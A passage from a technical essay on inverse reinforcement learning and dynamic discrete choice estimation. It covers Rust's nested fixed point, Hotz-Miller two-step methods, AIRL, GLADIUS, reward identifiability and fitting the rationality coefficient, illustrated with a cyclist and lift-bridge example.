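### Nested fixed point and two-step estimation

In 1987 Rust maximised the same kind of likelihood for the manager of a bus fleet, who decides in each period whether to replace an engine or keep maintaining it at a cost that rises with mileage. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm has an outer loop that searches over the parameters and an inner loop that solves the soft Bellman equation for each trial value. It can also estimate unknown transition parameters within the same likelihood, whereas the maximum entropy algorithm takes the transitions as given.

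Two methods can solve the inner loop. Repeatedly applying the Bellman equation multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$ on each pass, so reducing the error a thousandfold takes up to 135 passes when $\gamma=0.95$ and up to about 69,000 when $\gamma=0.9999$. Newton's method needs only a few steps, but according to Rawat and Rust each step takes on the order of $|S|^3$ operations, where $|S|$ is the number of states. That is about $10^9$ operations for 1,000 states and $10^{18}$ for a million, unless the problem has a special structure, such as a road map where each junction leads to only a few others. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so ten variables with 20 values each make about $10^{13}$ states.

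Su and Judd (2012) removed the inner loop by treating the values as extra unknowns and the Bellman equation as a constraint on the search. They reported large gains in speed, but Rawat and Rust attribute these to a comparison with a nested algorithm that solved the Bellman equation by simple iteration. When the nested algorithm uses Newton's method instead, the two approaches take roughly the same time.

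Hotz and Miller (1993) found a way to avoid solving the planning problem for every trial value. Their observation is that the record already shows how the person behaves later on. If the researcher first estimates the choice probabilities directly, say from the share of mornings on which the cyclist takes each street, then the expected future features no longer depend on the unknown weights. The choice probabilities become

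$$\pi_\theta(a|s) \propto \exp\big(\theta \cdot \hat F(s,a) + \hat e(s,a)\big),$$

where $\hat F(s,a)$ is the feature totals that follow from action $a$ under the observed behaviour, and $\hat e(s,a)$ is a correction for the entropy of later choices. With both in hand, the second step is as simple as the three-junction example, with $\hat F$ in the place of minutes and crossings. For a linear reward with $K$ features, the method solves $K+1$ systems of $|S|$ linear equations once, however many weights the search then tries.

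The weakness of the two-step estimator is its first step. If the cyclist has passed some junction only five times and taken route A every time, the observed share is 100%, which implies infinite log-odds. Errors in such estimates carry over to the weights, so the two-step estimator is less precise than the nested one. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) reduced this loss of precision by using the fitted weights to recompute the choice probabilities and then fitting the weights again. According to Rawat and Rust, if these rounds converge, they give the same estimate as Rust's algorithm while solving the planning problem fewer times.

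The two-step method still needs the transitions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, argues that when the researcher has to estimate them, the method only replaces one difficulty with another. Rust's algorithm becomes too slow as the number of state variables grows, while the two-step method needs too much data to estimate how all those variables change. I think this is right for methods that assume no particular form for the transitions, but a researcher who knows their form, as with a road map, avoids the data problem. The slowness may also be reducible. Rawat and Rust mention a 2026 estimator by Oğuz and Bray that avoids the inner loop by rewriting the Bellman equation, with reported speed-ups of up to a thousandfold.

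### A posterior over the weights

Maximum likelihood returns one set of weights even when the recorded behaviour supports many others. The Bayesian approach multiplies a prior distribution over rewards by the likelihood to give a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each reward is given the behaviour. With 100 mornings at each of junctions 1 and 2 and a flat prior, there is about a 95% probability that the cyclist treats one crossing as equivalent to between 1.4 and 2.6 minutes. The product $\beta w_c$ is less certain, with a range from about 0.5 to 2.3. The exchange rate between crossings and minutes can be estimated more precisely than $\beta w_c$ or the corresponding product for minutes, because errors in the two products tend to rise and fall together and so partly cancel in their ratio.

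For problems larger than this example, researchers usually have to sample from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir's method proposes a small change to the reward, compares the posterior probabilities of the old and new rewards, and accepts or rejects the change by a random rule that favours more probable rewards. Each comparison requires the values under the proposed reward, so drawing thousands of samples can require solving thousands of planning problems. The original method also requires known transitions.

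Newer methods compute the reward from optimal values, which only requires rearranging the Bellman equation, whereas computing optimal values from a reward is hard. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a neural network to learn a distribution over $Q^*$, which determines the distribution over rewards. The method needs no repeated planning, and in large environments it replaces the average over next states with sampled transitions, often just one. It was the first Bayesian method trained on Atari games directly from pixels. Its posterior is approximate because it treats uncertainty about the values as Gaussian, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian.

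### Large state spaces

When a state is an image or a page of text, nobody can list the states, let alone estimate the probability of moving from each to every other. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, replaces the backward and forward passes with a contest between two neural networks. One is a policy that acts in the environment or a simulator. The other is a classifier that learns to separate the policy's transitions from the demonstrator's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to make the two harder to separate. The classifier estimates the probability that a transition came from the demonstrator as

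$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a|s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

If the policy comes to match the demonstrator exactly, the best classifier outputs one half every time, which requires $f$ to equal the log of the demonstrator's choice probability. The hope is that $g$ will then represent the reward, and $h$ the value of the state each action leads to.

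Kang points out that at this ideal end point $f$ contains no information beyond the choice probabilities that Hotz and Miller started from. The only difficulty is dividing $f$ between $g$ and $h$. The division is provably correct, up to a constant, if the reward depends only on the state, each action has a single result, and the possible moves connect the states closely enough. The lift bridge violates the second condition because it may be up or down when the cyclist arrives. She chooses before she knows which, so her choice probability cannot depend on the outcome, but $f$ generally does because it includes $h(s')$.

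AIRL needs no formula for the transitions, but it must try out its policy in an environment or simulator, so it can't be used when the researcher has only recorded behaviour. Its computation consists of training a policy by reinforcement learning while the classifier keeps changing the target, and this training may not converge. Its advantage is that it can handle a wide range of problems. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialised fiction, in which the state included the text of the chapters. The study used the known payoff of zero for giving up the story to separate present from future reward.

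Other estimators use only the recorded transitions. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019) kept the two-step approach but replaced the average over possible next states with the next state that actually occurred, as in temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method. This avoids estimating the transitions, but one version of it can diverge. Kang gives an example with two states, both with a true value of zero, where the first always leads to the second. Suppose the estimated values must take the form $x$ and $2x$, and $\gamma=0.99$. Each update from the first state uses the next state's estimated value, $2x$, and so moves $x$ towards $1.98x$. If nearly all the data come from the first state, $x$ grows without limit, even though $x=0$ would give the correct values. Adusumilli and Eckardt's other version, a series of regressions, avoids a target that constantly changes with the estimate,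 but it still has no general guarantee of reaching the true values.

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) proposes GLADIUS, a more recent attempt to solve this problem when there are records of behaviour but no simulator. GLADIUS fits a neural network for $Q$ by minimising the sum of two terms. The first is the negative log-likelihood, which on its own would amount to behaviour cloning. It can't determine the level of $Q$ in each state, because adding the same number to the values of all the actions in a state leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The second term fixes that level by penalising violations of the soft Bellman equation for one action in each state. The researcher must know that action's reward in advance.

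Estimating that penalty directly from recorded transitions overstates it when outcomes are random. After the cyclist turns towards the bridge, the rest of her trip is worth −7 or −17, with an average of −9. Even if the network's value for the turn is exactly right, the squared difference between that value and what follows averages 16, because the bridge is sometimes up. Minimising this squared difference would distort $Q$ to make outcomes look more alike. GLADIUS trains a second network to predict the average of −9 and uses it to subtract the unwanted 16. The reward is then $Q$ minus $\gamma$ times the second network's prediction. The computation per training step depends on the sizes of the networks and the data batch, not on the number of states.

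Kang and colleagues tested the method on simulated bus managers. With 1,000 buses observed for 100 periods each, the average error in the estimated reward was 0.52% for GLADIUS, 0.71% for Rust's algorithm and 72% for behaviour cloning. With 5,000 buses, the error was 0.12% for GLADIUS and 0.40% for Rust's algorithm. GLADIUS, which uses a neural network, surprisingly beat Rust's maximum likelihood method even though the latter was given the transitions and the correct linear form of the reward. This is partly because the error measure weights each mileage by how often it occurs, and most of the data came from mileages of 1 to 5. At a mileage of 10, which had no observations, Rust's algorithm was closer to the true reward of −10, estimating −10.12 compared with −9.36 for GLADIUS.

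In their more important test, Kang and colleagues added up to 100 irrelevant variables to the state. With 100, there are about $10^{130}$ possible states, too many for Rust's algorithm. The error of GLADIUS rose from 1.2% with two such variables to 11.4% with 100. This is strong evidence that the number of states alone no longer prevents estimation, though the extra variables were noise that affected neither the reward nor the mileage. Real variables that influence one another would be a harder test. The simulated managers also chose exactly as the demonstrator model assumes, so these errors measure how well the method computes the answer when the model is true.

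## What behaviour alone cannot determine

Different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour, so more data and better algorithms can't remove every uncertainty about a reward. Even a researcher who knew the probability of every action in every state would have to choose between such rewards on other grounds. Economists call this the identification problem. It matters because rewards that fit past behaviour equally well can imply different behaviour when circumstances change.

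### The scale of the reward

To prove that only the product of $\beta$ and the reward weights affects behaviour, multiply every weight by a positive constant $c$ and divide $\beta$ by $c$. For ordinary optimal values, the proof starts from the Bellman equation with the new reward $cR$. If $Q^*$ solves the equation for $R$, then $cQ^*$ solves it for $cR$:

$$cR(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\max_{a'} cQ^*(s',a') = cQ^*(s,a),$$

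because multiplying every option by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. The exponent in the softmax formula becomes $(\beta/c)(cQ^*)=\beta Q^*$, so every probability stays the same.

For soft values whose entropy term has weight $1/\beta$, the new value of a state is

$$\frac{c}{\beta}\log\sum_a \exp\Big(\frac{\beta}{c}\,cQ^{\text{soft}}(s,a)\Big) = cV^{\text{soft}}(s).$$

Soft values therefore grow by the factor $c$ as well, and it cancels in the same way.

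The second proof requires the weight of the entropy term to grow in proportion to the reward, from $1/\beta$ to $c/\beta$. Ghosal and colleagues keep that weight at 1, so the cancellation is not exact in their formula. In the two-step trip with three equally long routes, having two of them on the right adds $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the value of turning right, whatever $\beta$ is. The odds of turning right are then $2^{\beta}$, so the cyclist turns right on 67% of mornings when $\beta=1$ and 80% when $\beta=2$. A researcher could apparently infer $\beta$ from the cyclist's turns.

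That estimate would come from the functional form alone. The bonus for having two routes is 0.69 minutes if the reward is in minutes, but 0.69 hours, or 42 minutes, if it is in hours. If entropy is weighted by $1/\beta$, the odds are 2 for every $\beta$, so her turns contain no information about $\beta$. One-off choices have no later entropy to count, so the scale problem holds exactly under either formula.

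Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention. The three-junction example gave 0.693 for the product of $\beta$ and the cost of a minute, and 1.386 for the product of $\beta$ and the cost of a crossing. The usual conventions divide these products differently:

| Convention | $\beta$ | Cost of a minute | Cost of a crossing | Assumption when comparing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ set to 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.39 | Everyone is equally noisy |
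| Weights of length 1 | 1.55 | 0.45 | 0.89 | Everyone's preferences are equally strong overall |
| One known reward | 0.69 | 1 | 2 | A minute costs everyone the same |

All three conventions make a crossing as bad as two minutes and predict the same choices. But they give different descriptions of a second cyclist whose products of $\beta$ and the reward weights are half as large as the first cyclist's. With $\beta$ set to 1, she cares half as much about both minutes and crossings. Under the other two conventions, she cares just as much as the first cyclist but chooses more noisily. The unit-length convention also depends on how the researcher measures the features. Recording time in hours instead of minutes would raise the first cyclist's $\beta$ from 1.55 to 41.6. Researchers can also make the reward known by telling the person what to pursue, as in a calibration task. This assumes that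 people adopt the reward they are given and pursue it as noisily as they pursue their own goals.

### Moving reward between now and later

Behaviour also leaves open when the reward arrives. Choose any number $h(s)$ for each state, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,h(s') - h(s).$$

The reward for each move now adds the next state's number, discounted by one step, and subtracts the current state's number, $h(s)$. The value of every action in state $s$ therefore falls by $h(s)$, which leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Ng and colleagues described this change in 1999 as potential-based reward shaping, where $h$ is the potential.

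Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed how large the resulting family of rewards is. They assumed that the transitions, the discount factor and $\beta$ are known and that the person follows the soft Bellman model. Whatever value a researcher assigns to each state, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. A reward table for the Pittsburgh taxi drivers would therefore leave over 300,000 numbers undetermined, one for each road segment, however much driving the researcher observed.

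If the researcher assigns every state a value of zero, the corresponding member of the family is the reward $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a|s)$, where $\pi(a|s)$ is the observed choice probability, and no further calculation is needed. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. It fits the behaviour perfectly, but it is only behaviour cloning with the result relabelled as a reward.

The lift bridge example shows how these rewards differ. Let $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=1$, and suppose the city then keeps the bridge down permanently.

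| Reward function | Turn towards bridge | Rest of trip, bridge down | Rest of trip, bridge up | Reliable street | Takes bridge now | Takes bridge if always down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −3 | −7 | −17 | −11 | 27% | 73% |
| Shaped | −1 | −7 | −27 | −11 | 27% | 95% |
| Trivial | −1.31 | 0 | 0 | −0.31 | 27% | 27% |

The shaped reward attaches a potential of 10 to arriving at a raised bridge. Turning towards the bridge has a 20% chance of earning this 10, which adds 2 to the expected reward for the turn, and the cyclist loses the 10 again when she rides on. If the bridge is always down, the turn still earns the extra 2, but she never reaches a raised bridge and so never loses the 10. The shaped reward therefore makes the bridge look too attractive. The trivial reward puts the whole disadvantage of the bridge into the turn itself. It gives no penalty for waiting at a raised bridge,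 so removing the wait doesn't make the bridge any more attractive.

Building the reward from a few features removes most of this ambiguity. No weights on minutes and crossings could remove the penalty for the last stretch of the trip, so a researcher who uses only those two features cannot infer the trivial reward. The answer then depends on choosing the right features.

### Anchor actions

Economists often resolve the ambiguity with an anchor action, which is an action in each state whose reward the researcher knows in advance. This supplies one number per state, exactly as many as are missing. If $a_s$ is the anchor in state $s$, the softmax formula gives

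$$V^{\text{soft}}(s) = Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a_s) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a_s|s).$$

The Bellman equation sets $Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a_s)$ equal to the known reward for $a_s$ plus the discounted value of the next state. Combining this with the observed probability of choosing $a_s$ gives one linear equation per state, and solving these equations gives the value of every state. The observed log-odds then give the values of the other actions, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each gives its reward.

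The method depends on giving the anchor the correct reward. Zero is plausible for a reader who gives up a serial, because they get nothing further from it, but many researchers set the anchor's reward to zero for convenience. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) point out that choice data alone cannot refute this normalisation, even though the normalisation can change the model's predictions for new circumstances.

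At a raised bridge the cyclist can only wait and then ride on, so that action must be the anchor. Suppose the researcher sets its reward at −12 when the true value is −17. For the model to reproduce the 27% of mornings on which she takes the bridge, the reward for turning towards it must then be −4 instead of −3. The model fits the record perfectly, so the researcher cannot detect the error from the record. But if the bridge stays down, the model predicts that she will use it half the time, when the true figure is 73%.

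Some predictions are correct even when the anchor is wrong. If roadworks add two minutes to the approach to the bridge, the researcher subtracts 2 from the reward for the turn, and the true, shaped, trivial and wrongly anchored rewards all predict that the demonstrator will take the bridge on 5% of mornings. They agree because the potentials still cancel when a known amount is added to the reward. The potentials no longer cancel if the bridge is up more or less often, because they were set using the old probabilities.

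### Watching the same person in different environments

When the bridge is always down, the cyclist takes it on 73% of mornings, and only the true reward of the four predicts this, so a researcher who also observes her under this condition can identify it. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that observing two people with the same reward, or one person twice, determines the reward up to an added constant if the transitions or discount factors differ enough between the two cases. The constant doesn't affect behaviour in a decision problem that never ends, because adding the same number to every reward changes the value of every action equally.

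*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives "enough" an exact meaning in terms of shaping. The true reward can't be identified if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn it into the same false reward. The cyclist's two environments fail this test. A reward of −8 for the turn, −2 for the rest of the trip with the bridge down and −12 with it up fits both periods as well as the true −3, −7 and −17. She never makes the turn without riding the road beyond it, so the researcher can't tell how much she dislikes each.

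Environments that differ only slightly do little to distinguish the rewards in practice. If the bridge were up on 19% of mornings instead of 20%, she would take it 28.9% of the time under the true reward and 31.0% under the shaped reward. A researcher would need to observe about 2,000 mornings to tell these apart. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity because researchers have to estimate the policies and transitions from data.

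A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. As time runs out, a person with unchanging preferences plans over a shorter and shorter future, so a researcher can separate present from future reward by comparing the person's behaviour at different times. Cao and colleagues proved that this comparison determines the reward up to a constant if the researcher knows the final payoff and the person's possible actions lead to sufficiently varied paths. A researcher may also not need to identify the reward fully. According to Rawat and Rust, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that rewards learned in sufficiently varied environments can transfer to new ones even if they remain partly undetermined.

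None of this determines the scale of the reward. The theorems assume $\beta$ is known. If $\beta$ is unknown, multiplying the reward by $c$ and dividing $\beta$ by $c$ leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment.

### The discount factor

Someone may skip exercise because they find it very unpleasant (a low reward) or because they care little about their health in ten years (a low discount factor $\gamma$). Abbring and Daljord show that, once the anchor is in place, some set of rewards fits the choices perfectly for every $\gamma$ in $[0, 1)$. Researchers therefore usually assume a value, such as 0.95.

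To estimate $\gamma$, a researcher needs two situations in which an action has the same immediate reward but different later consequences. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord take an example from American drug insurance, in which patients paid 25% of the price of their medicines while their total spending for the year was between \$275 and \$2,510, and the full price above that. A given medicine costs a patient the same today at a running total of \$1,000 or \$2,400, but buying it at \$2,400 leaves the patient much closer to paying full price. Only patients who look ahead will therefore cut back near the limit.

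Abbring and Daljord proved that such a comparison generally only narrows $\gamma$ to a finite list of values, not to a single value as many economists had assumed, and even this requires excluding values very close to 1. In one of their examples, with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit equally well. This can happen because $\gamma$ also affects how much the two futures differ in value, so a person who cares little about a large difference can react just as strongly as one who cares a great deal about a small difference.

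Some problems have a unique solution for $\gamma$. In Rust's bus example, replacing the engine resets the mileage to zero, so what happens next does not depend on the old mileage, and this makes the equation for $\gamma$ linear. The researcher must still assume that running the bus costs the same at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord consider questionable for that fleet. If people are present-biased, meaning that they give extra weight to immediate outcomes, there are two discount parameters to find, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) requires at least two exclusion restrictions.

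Another approach is to observe several people who want the same thing but look ahead by different amounts. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. With two simulated experts in a small test problem, some reward explained the experts' behaviour perfectly for every pair of discount factors, and about 40% of those rewards generalised badly to new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors allowed a perfect fit in all three problems they tried. Each extra expert adds an equation for every state and action but only one unknown value per state and one discount factor, so there are soon wrong combinations that no reward fits.

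Rawat and Rust describe this result as identifying both rewards and discount factors. I think that claim is too strong for real data. The three-expert result comes from a search in three small simulated problems where the researchers knew each policy exactly. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm accepts more solutions in practice, because it matches the experts' behaviour only to within a tolerance. Real people also may not share the same reward.

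### Goals and planning

All these results assume that the researcher knows the general form of the demonstrator model. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It defines a planner as any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, such as the Boltzmann-rational model with a particular $\beta$. A person's planner includes all of their skill, biases and errors.

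Behaviour can determine only a combination of planner and reward. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy, so even complete knowledge of someone's policy rules out no reward function. This matters for a machine that acts on the person's behalf, because it may incur high regret, which is the true reward it loses by not acting optimally. Whatever the machine does, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which its regret would be at least half the worst possible.

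Armstrong and Mindermann would accept the objection that nobody's mind works like a planner that ignores what the person wants, but they argue that this judgement does not come from the behaviour. They compare their argument to David Hume's claim that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be the case without a further assumption.

A better objection is that researchers can study how people think as well as what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want her opponent Bob to win, to flatter him, and have concluded from his confident manner that he will. She acts the same way in both cases, but her calculations differ, so someone who could inspect them might be able to tell which goal she has. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but the investigator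 must already know what the parts of the calculation stand for, and nobody has labelled those parts in a brain.

The next premise is that absurd combinations fit as well as sensible ones. Armstrong and Mindermann construct several:

- a person who wants nothing and follows the observed policy regardless
- a person who gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and greedily collects it
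- a person who has the opposite of the true reward and is as bad at pursuing it as the real person is good at pursuing theirs.

The soft Bellman model already allows the reversed person, because the proof of the scale problem also works for $c=-1$. A cyclist with $\beta=1$ who dislikes delay behaves exactly like one with $\beta=-1$ who enjoys it but systematically chooses against it. Researchers exclude the second cyclist by requiring $\beta$ to be positive. This is a reasonable assumption about people, but no record of the cyclist's trips could establish it.

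The last premise is that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The first two absurd pairs add only a few lines of code to the policy, which puts them close to the minimum. The reversed pair adds only two minus signs to the true one.

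They also argue that the true pair is probably more complex than the absurd pairs, because it must specify every bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this as a conjecture, supported by evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. Even if the conjecture is false, Occam's razor would still not identify the true pair, because the true reward and its opposite would be almost equally simple.

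Armstrong and Mindermann answer several attempts to repair the simplicity principle. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a suitably chosen language the true planner-reward pair would be the shortest, but choosing that language requires already knowing the true pair. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the absurd pairs either, because the planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the policy. Another proposal requires the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but a pair describing a person who wants nothing in half of all situations and greedily collects rewards in the other half could meet that requirement.

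Another proposal is to treat biases as the best use of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved, which would make the planner predictable. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this is extremely hard in practice and assumes that people want what evolution selected for.

People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree, which is the most natural objection to this result. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The result therefore rules out inference without assumptions, but leaves open how much a researcher could learn with a few good ones. Learning the planner from data is possible in principle if another source reveals the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse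 and Abate, 2024) reports that Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps in 2019 and met significant practical difficulties.

Weak assumptions about human psychology are enough to dismiss the absurd pairs. For example, if we assume that people usually choose the better option when the choice is easy, we can rule out the cyclist who wants to be late. It is harder to choose between two plausible explanations. Suppose she takes the bridge on half of all mornings, although it is a minute slower on average. She may enjoy the river enough to make up for that minute, or she may care only about time and believe that the bridge is up on one morning in ten, when it is really up on one in five. Both explanations predict that she takes the bridge exactly half the time, so recording more of the same trips would not distinguish them. Asking her how often she thinks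 the bridge is up would help.

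## Estimating the rationality coefficient

Fixing $\beta$ at 1 does no harm if the reward weights can take any size. But if something limits their size, such as a unit-length constraint or a prior that favours rewards of a certain size, a wrong $\beta$ can distort the weights relative to each other.

With weights of length 1, the cyclist's choices at the first two junctions imply that $\beta$ is 1.55 and that a crossing is as bad for her as two extra minutes. Suppose the researcher keeps the length at 1 but sets $\beta$ to 0.5, about a third of the correct value, and finds the most likely weights. A crossing now appears only as bad as one extra minute. With $\beta$ this small, the model can match her taking route A on 80% of mornings at junction 1 only if route A is much better, so the fit shifts weight from crossings to minutes. If the researcher sets $\beta$ to 5, about three times the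 correct value, the fit shifts weight from minutes to crossings, and a crossing appears as bad as 2.6 extra minutes.

### Estimates from the record itself

With enough data, the researcher can avoid this error by estimating $\beta$ and the normalised weights together. For a linear reward, this takes no extra work. The researcher fits the products of $\beta$ and the weights as a single unconstrained vector, takes its length as $\beta$, and divides the vector by $\beta$ to get the weights. The figure of 1.55 comes from this calculation.

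A second method averages over the rewards the person might have:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_{\beta} \sum_{r} P(r) \prod_{j} P(c_j \mid r, \beta),$$

where $P(r)$ is the prior probability of reward $r$ and $c_j$ is the person's $j$th choice. Suppose the cyclist takes the same one of two routes on 8 mornings out of 10. The researcher doesn't know which she prefers, but thinks it equally likely that either is better for her by the equivalent of one minute. The estimate is then about 1.4, because at that value she would take her preferred route 80% of the time, whichever it is. Her consistency reveals the noise even though her goal is unknown. However, the prior had to state how much better the preferred route is. If it had said two minutes, the estimate would have been half as large.

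Ghosal and colleagues mention this kind of averaging as a practical alternative to the simpler method they used. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes the demonstrator's $\beta$ as an input and leaves inferring it along with the values to future work.

### Calibration tasks

In a calibration task, the researcher assigns the reward, so only $\beta$ remains to be found. If the person chooses $c_j$ from a set of options $C_j$ under the assigned reward $r'$, the maximum likelihood estimate is

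$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_{\beta} \sum_j \Big[\beta\, r'(c_j) - \log \sum_{c \in C_j} \exp\big(\beta\, r'(c)\big)\Big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that, at the fitted $\beta$, the person's expected reward under the model equals the reward they actually earned. Expected reward increases with $\beta$ unless all the options are equally good, so there is at most one solution and a computer can find it quickly. For a demonstration with many steps, the soft value of each action replaces $r'(c)$.

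Suppose a researcher asks the cyclist to care only about travel time and offers her 20 choices between routes that differ by one minute. If she picks the faster route 15 times, the odds are 3 to 1 and $\hat\beta$ is $\log 3$, or 1.1 per minute. With only 20 choices, the 95% range is wide, from about 0.1 to 2.1. If she picks the faster route every time, the estimate is infinite, so a good calibration task includes some choices hard enough to produce mistakes.

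Suppose the researcher applies this $\beta$ of 1.1 to the demonstrator's ordinary trips, where the product of $\beta$ and the penalty per minute was 0.693. Dividing by 1.1 gives a penalty of 0.63 per minute, instead of the 1 assigned in the task. She may care less about a minute on her own trips than the researcher told her to in the task, or she may choose more carelessly when nobody has set her a target, and her behaviour would be the same in both cases.

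Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the person must first adopt the assigned reward. They cite a driving-simulator study in which this kind of calibration worked well, but expect it to be difficult in other settings.

### How much a fitted coefficient helps

Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration on a grid of 10 by 10 coloured squares, where the reward for each step depended on which of four colours the person landed on. The four rewards formed a vector of length 1, so the weights could not absorb an error in $\beta$. Moves went wrong with probability 0.1. The simulated people gave three kinds of feedback:

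- a demonstration, in which they steered through the grid
- a comparison, in which they picked the better of two paths
- a stop, in which they saw a planned path and chose where it should end.

For each kind of feedback, the researchers assigned four random calibration rewards, collected five responses to each, and fitted $\beta$ to the 20 responses. They then collected five responses under a new reward and inferred that reward by computing the posterior over 1,000 candidates. They mainly measured regret, scaled so that 0 means acting on the average inferred reward does as well as acting on the true one, and 1 means it does no better than acting at random.

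When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann-rational model, the fitted $\beta$ was off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average, and inference with it worked about as well as with the true value. Leaving $\beta$ at 1 was significantly worse than fitting it when people were much noisier than $\beta = 1$ implies. How much worse depends partly on the units of reward, because they determine how much rationality $\beta = 1$ assumes.

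A harder test is whether fitting $\beta$ helps when the model of the person is wrong. The researchers simulated people with three biases. Myopic people used too low a discount factor. Extreme-focused people gave too much weight to the most rewarding moment of a trip, and in the limit cared about nothing else. Optimistic people planned with distorted transition probabilities,

$$\tilde T(s'|s,a) \propto T(s'|s,a)\,\exp\big(\tau\,[R(s,a) + \gamma V(s')]\big),$$

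so a positive $\tau$ made good outcomes seem more likely than they were, and a negative one made them seem less likely. All of them chose by softmax with $\beta=1$, but over their distorted values.

For demonstrations, fitting $\beta$ reduced regret for myopic and extreme-focused people. When people had both biases at moderate strength, regret was 0.37 with the default $\beta$, 0.11 with the fitted value, and 0.05 for a method given the exact biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the improvement over the default is fairly clear, but the difference between the fitted value and the exact biases is not. Fitting also helped with comparisons from myopic people, but made little difference with their stops.

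Fitting $\beta$ didn't help with optimistic people. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best $\beta$ for an optimist varied considerably between rewards, so a value fitted on the calibration rewards didn't work well for a new one. The lift bridge example helps explain why. If the cyclist has $\beta=1$ but underestimates how often the bridge is up, she may take the bridge on half of all mornings, even though it is slower on average. A researcher who knows the true average and calibrates on this choice gets $\beta=0$, while one who calibrates on streets without bridges gets $\beta=1$. No single coefficient describes her, because her error goes in one direction and depends on which parts of the trip involve chance.

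The researchers also looked for a way to predict when fitting would fail. At extreme levels of optimism, the simulated behaviour was far from anything the Boltzmann model could produce under any reward. But fitting could also fail when the behaviour matched the model well. With a discount factor of 0.1, myopic people behaved almost exactly like Boltzmann-rational ones, and their fitted $\beta$ was stable across rewards. The inferred reward was still worse than when the bias was known, because nearly all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour equally well.

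Seven people aged 21 to 58 then took part in a study on the same kind of grid. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult: the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and saw how long each path spent on each colour. The researchers fitted $\beta$ to four of the rewards and used it to infer the fifth, repeating this for each reward, which gave 35 trials.

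The fitted coefficient beat the default for demonstrations ($p=0.02$) but made no significant difference for comparisons ($p=0.34$), which people answered almost perfectly. The largest gain came when the program could choose which kind of feedback to use ($p=0.0001$). The sample was only seven people, and if the tests treated the 35 trials as independent, these $p$-values are too small. The study also assigned every reward, including the one used for testing, so it supports reusing $\beta$ from one assigned reward to another but gives no evidence that $\beta$ carries over to people's own goals.

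### Is it safer to underestimate?

Ghosal and colleagues advise researchers who can't estimate $\beta$ accurately to err on the low side. In their simulations, assuming that people were more rational than they were raised regret considerably, while the opposite error did little harm. When they inferred rewards from myopic demonstrations, lowering the assumed value from 1 to 0.5 brought the results closer to those with a fitted $\beta$, and raising it to 5 made them worse. They support the advice with three propositions about a person who picks option $c_h$. Each is partly right, and all three are easier to assess with the probability of that choice written out:

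$$P(c_h|r,\hat\beta) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{c\neq c_h}\exp\big(-\hat\beta\,[r(c_h)-r(c)]\big)}.$$

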